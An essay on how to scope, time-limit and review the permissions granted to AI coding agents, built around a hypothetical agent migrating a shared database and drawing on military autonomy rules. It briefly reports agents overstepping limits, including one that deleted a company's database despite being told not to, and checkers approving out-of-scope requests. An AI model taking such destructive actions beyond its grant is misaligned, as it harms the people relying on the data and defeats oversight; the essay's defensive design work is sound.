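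Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a failing test in its billing program. The test fails because the database lacks a column. The agent's login allows it to add the column by running a migration, a script that changes a database's structure. Nothing in the agent's instructions or files shows that three other teams use the same database.

AI agents do make mistakes like this. Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour includes attempted migrations on a live database, and the errors the company wants auto mode to block include mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

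Published scales of autonomy classify such cases by how much the user takes part. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. It adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which would classify the migration roughly as follows.

| User's role | What happens to the migration |
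|---|---|
| Operator | The user decides on it and may ask the agent for help |
| Collaborator | The two share the work, and the user can take over this step |
| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user how to handle the database |
| Approver | The agent prepares it and asks for a yes or no |
| Observer | The agent runs it, and the user can only read the log or shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues, which instead links levels of autonomy to how general the AI is. Treating the level as a choice seems wiser, because somebody then has to answer for it, and wider permission doesn't seem to come automatically with a better model.

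An agent's level alone is a poor measure of its risk. An agent in the "observer" row that works on a throwaway copy of the database can do less harm than one in the "approver" row with a login to live data and a tired user. Somebody also has to decide which resources the agent may use. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates the actions an agent may take from the resources it may use, and proposes turning plain-language instructions into structured rules that people can audit. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an instruction or a session often only implies permission at present, with no explicit grant that anyone could check.

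The weapons record suggests four rules for writing and keeping such grants.

### Name the database, not the kind of database

The company could let the agent change "test databases" or just one named scratch database. If somebody once labelled the shared database "test", only the broader permission covers it. The Pentagon made a similar distinction in 2023, when it ruled out treating a whole class or type of target as a specific target group.

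The experiments by Yang and colleagues support giving agents specific permissions, and suggest that this need not make them less useful. When each request included explicit limits, the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. But those limits were conditions, not lists of permitted objects, so the results support describing permitted objects narrowly as much as naming them.

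A name also doesn't help a checker that can't tell what the name refers to. Even when the limits were stated, automatic checkers approved 60 percent of out-of-scope requests to cancel computing jobs, because a request might contain only a job's number. The rate fell to 4 percent when the researchers also showed the checkers the output of the agent's earlier commands, which could include each job's owner.

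This rule requires somebody to know the right objects in advance, but people often give a bug to an agent because they don't know where the fault is. A newer extension to OAuth can carry details such as an amount and a recipient. But according to *Beyond OAuth*, each call would then need its own permission, which brings back step-by-step confirmation.

### Stop or ask when nobody answers

The Department of Defense requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended to end it or get an operator's input. An AI agent usually loses contact with its operator when the programmer goes home. Under the same rule, the agent would treat silence as a refusal, so it would write the migration without running it and report why the test still fails. Claude Code likewise ends the process after repeated blocks if no user can answer.

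An instruction to stop is not enough. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked. The billing agent's login should therefore be unable to change the shared database until a person approves the change.

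Under this rule, if an agent gets stuck at a random point in a ten-hour night, the company loses five hours of work on average. Companies that run agents overnight, as Nuro does, might respond by approving more in advance, much as an army might select a whole formation of tanks so that its drones don't have to break off an attack. It would be better for the agent to present its plan before the programmer leaves, since users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

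### Compare each change with the first approval

Suppose the company first let the agent edit test files, then run the tests, then install software, then create temporary databases. Now somebody proposes letting it run migrations on the shared database. This would be a large step from the first approval, because the agent began with text files that anyone could restore and would end with data that three other teams depend on. But it looks like a small step for an agent that already creates databases.

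Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. They would require renewal if, for example, the agent gained a tool that could manipulate a database, but would allow a faster procedure for minor updates to a version that had already passed. Small changes could then add up unnoticed if reviewers compared each update only with the last one.

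The drawback is that first approvals become outdated. The people who wrote this one had hardly used the agent and were perhaps too cautious, and the company may have changed the model several times since. Judging every request against the first approval could block permissions that experience has justified. The company could reduce this problem by reviewing all the current permissions together once or twice a year and asking whether it would give them all to a new agent at once. If it would, it can adopt them as the new baseline.

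### Let the permission expire

Suppose the programmer warns the other teams and then approves the migration. If the permission has no end date, an agent asked next month to "remove unused tables" can use it too. The programmer could instead grant it for one migration, or for two hours. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would limit standing permissions to routine, reversible work and give agents access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task.

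Expiry becomes harder to manage if the agent hands part of the job to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) sets out the principle that each handover may narrow the permissions but never widen them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that enforces this with cryptography, though a model may still choose too broad a permission at the start. Another design lets people cancel one link in a chain of delegation, but an agent shared by several chains stays authorised if another chain to it is still valid. This avoids breaking other people's work, but after a programmer withdraws a permission, the agent may still have it through somebody else.

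Renewals also add to the prompts people must answer. A team with 40 permissions that lapse every month would face about two renewals each working day, and its members might soon approve them without reading them. A permission that expires halfway through a migration could leave the database partly changed, so expiry should block new actions but let the current one finish.

### One history, from a field driven by war

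The weapons record is a single, unrepresentative history, so it can't establish a general tendency. A study of target reselection picks weapons that can select or switch targets, and people had already delegated a good deal to those weapons. War also adds pressures, such as jamming, that most offices never face. CSIS warns the Pentagon that indefinite caution carries its own risk because Russia learns from every engagement. A company faces no comparable risk when its billing agent waits until morning. Growth in discretion under wartime pressure is therefore poor evidence that discretion would grow without that pressure.

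Someone who started from the history of administrative law, rather than weapons, might expect limits on delegation to hold. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims, and administrative law sets rules for what legislatures can delegate and how to keep the agencies in line. Caputo (2025) draws on this law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, but chose it for its lessons about keeping control, so it is a selected case as well.

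A fairer test would be to choose several fields, perhaps medical devices, trading software and industrial robots, before checking how their limits changed, and then count how often limits widened and narrowed in each. Without that count, the claim that limits on agents tend to widen is a hypothesis that the weapons record suggests but can't confirm.

Most of the rules don't depend on that claim. Naming the database would protect the three other teams even if no agent's permissions ever widened again. The exception is comparing changes with the first approval, which is worth the trouble only if permissions keep changing, as Claude Code's did in 2026. Companies can also test the rules on agents directly. For example, a company could give half its teams permissions that expire, then, after six months, compare what each team's agents can still reach and how much work they have finished.
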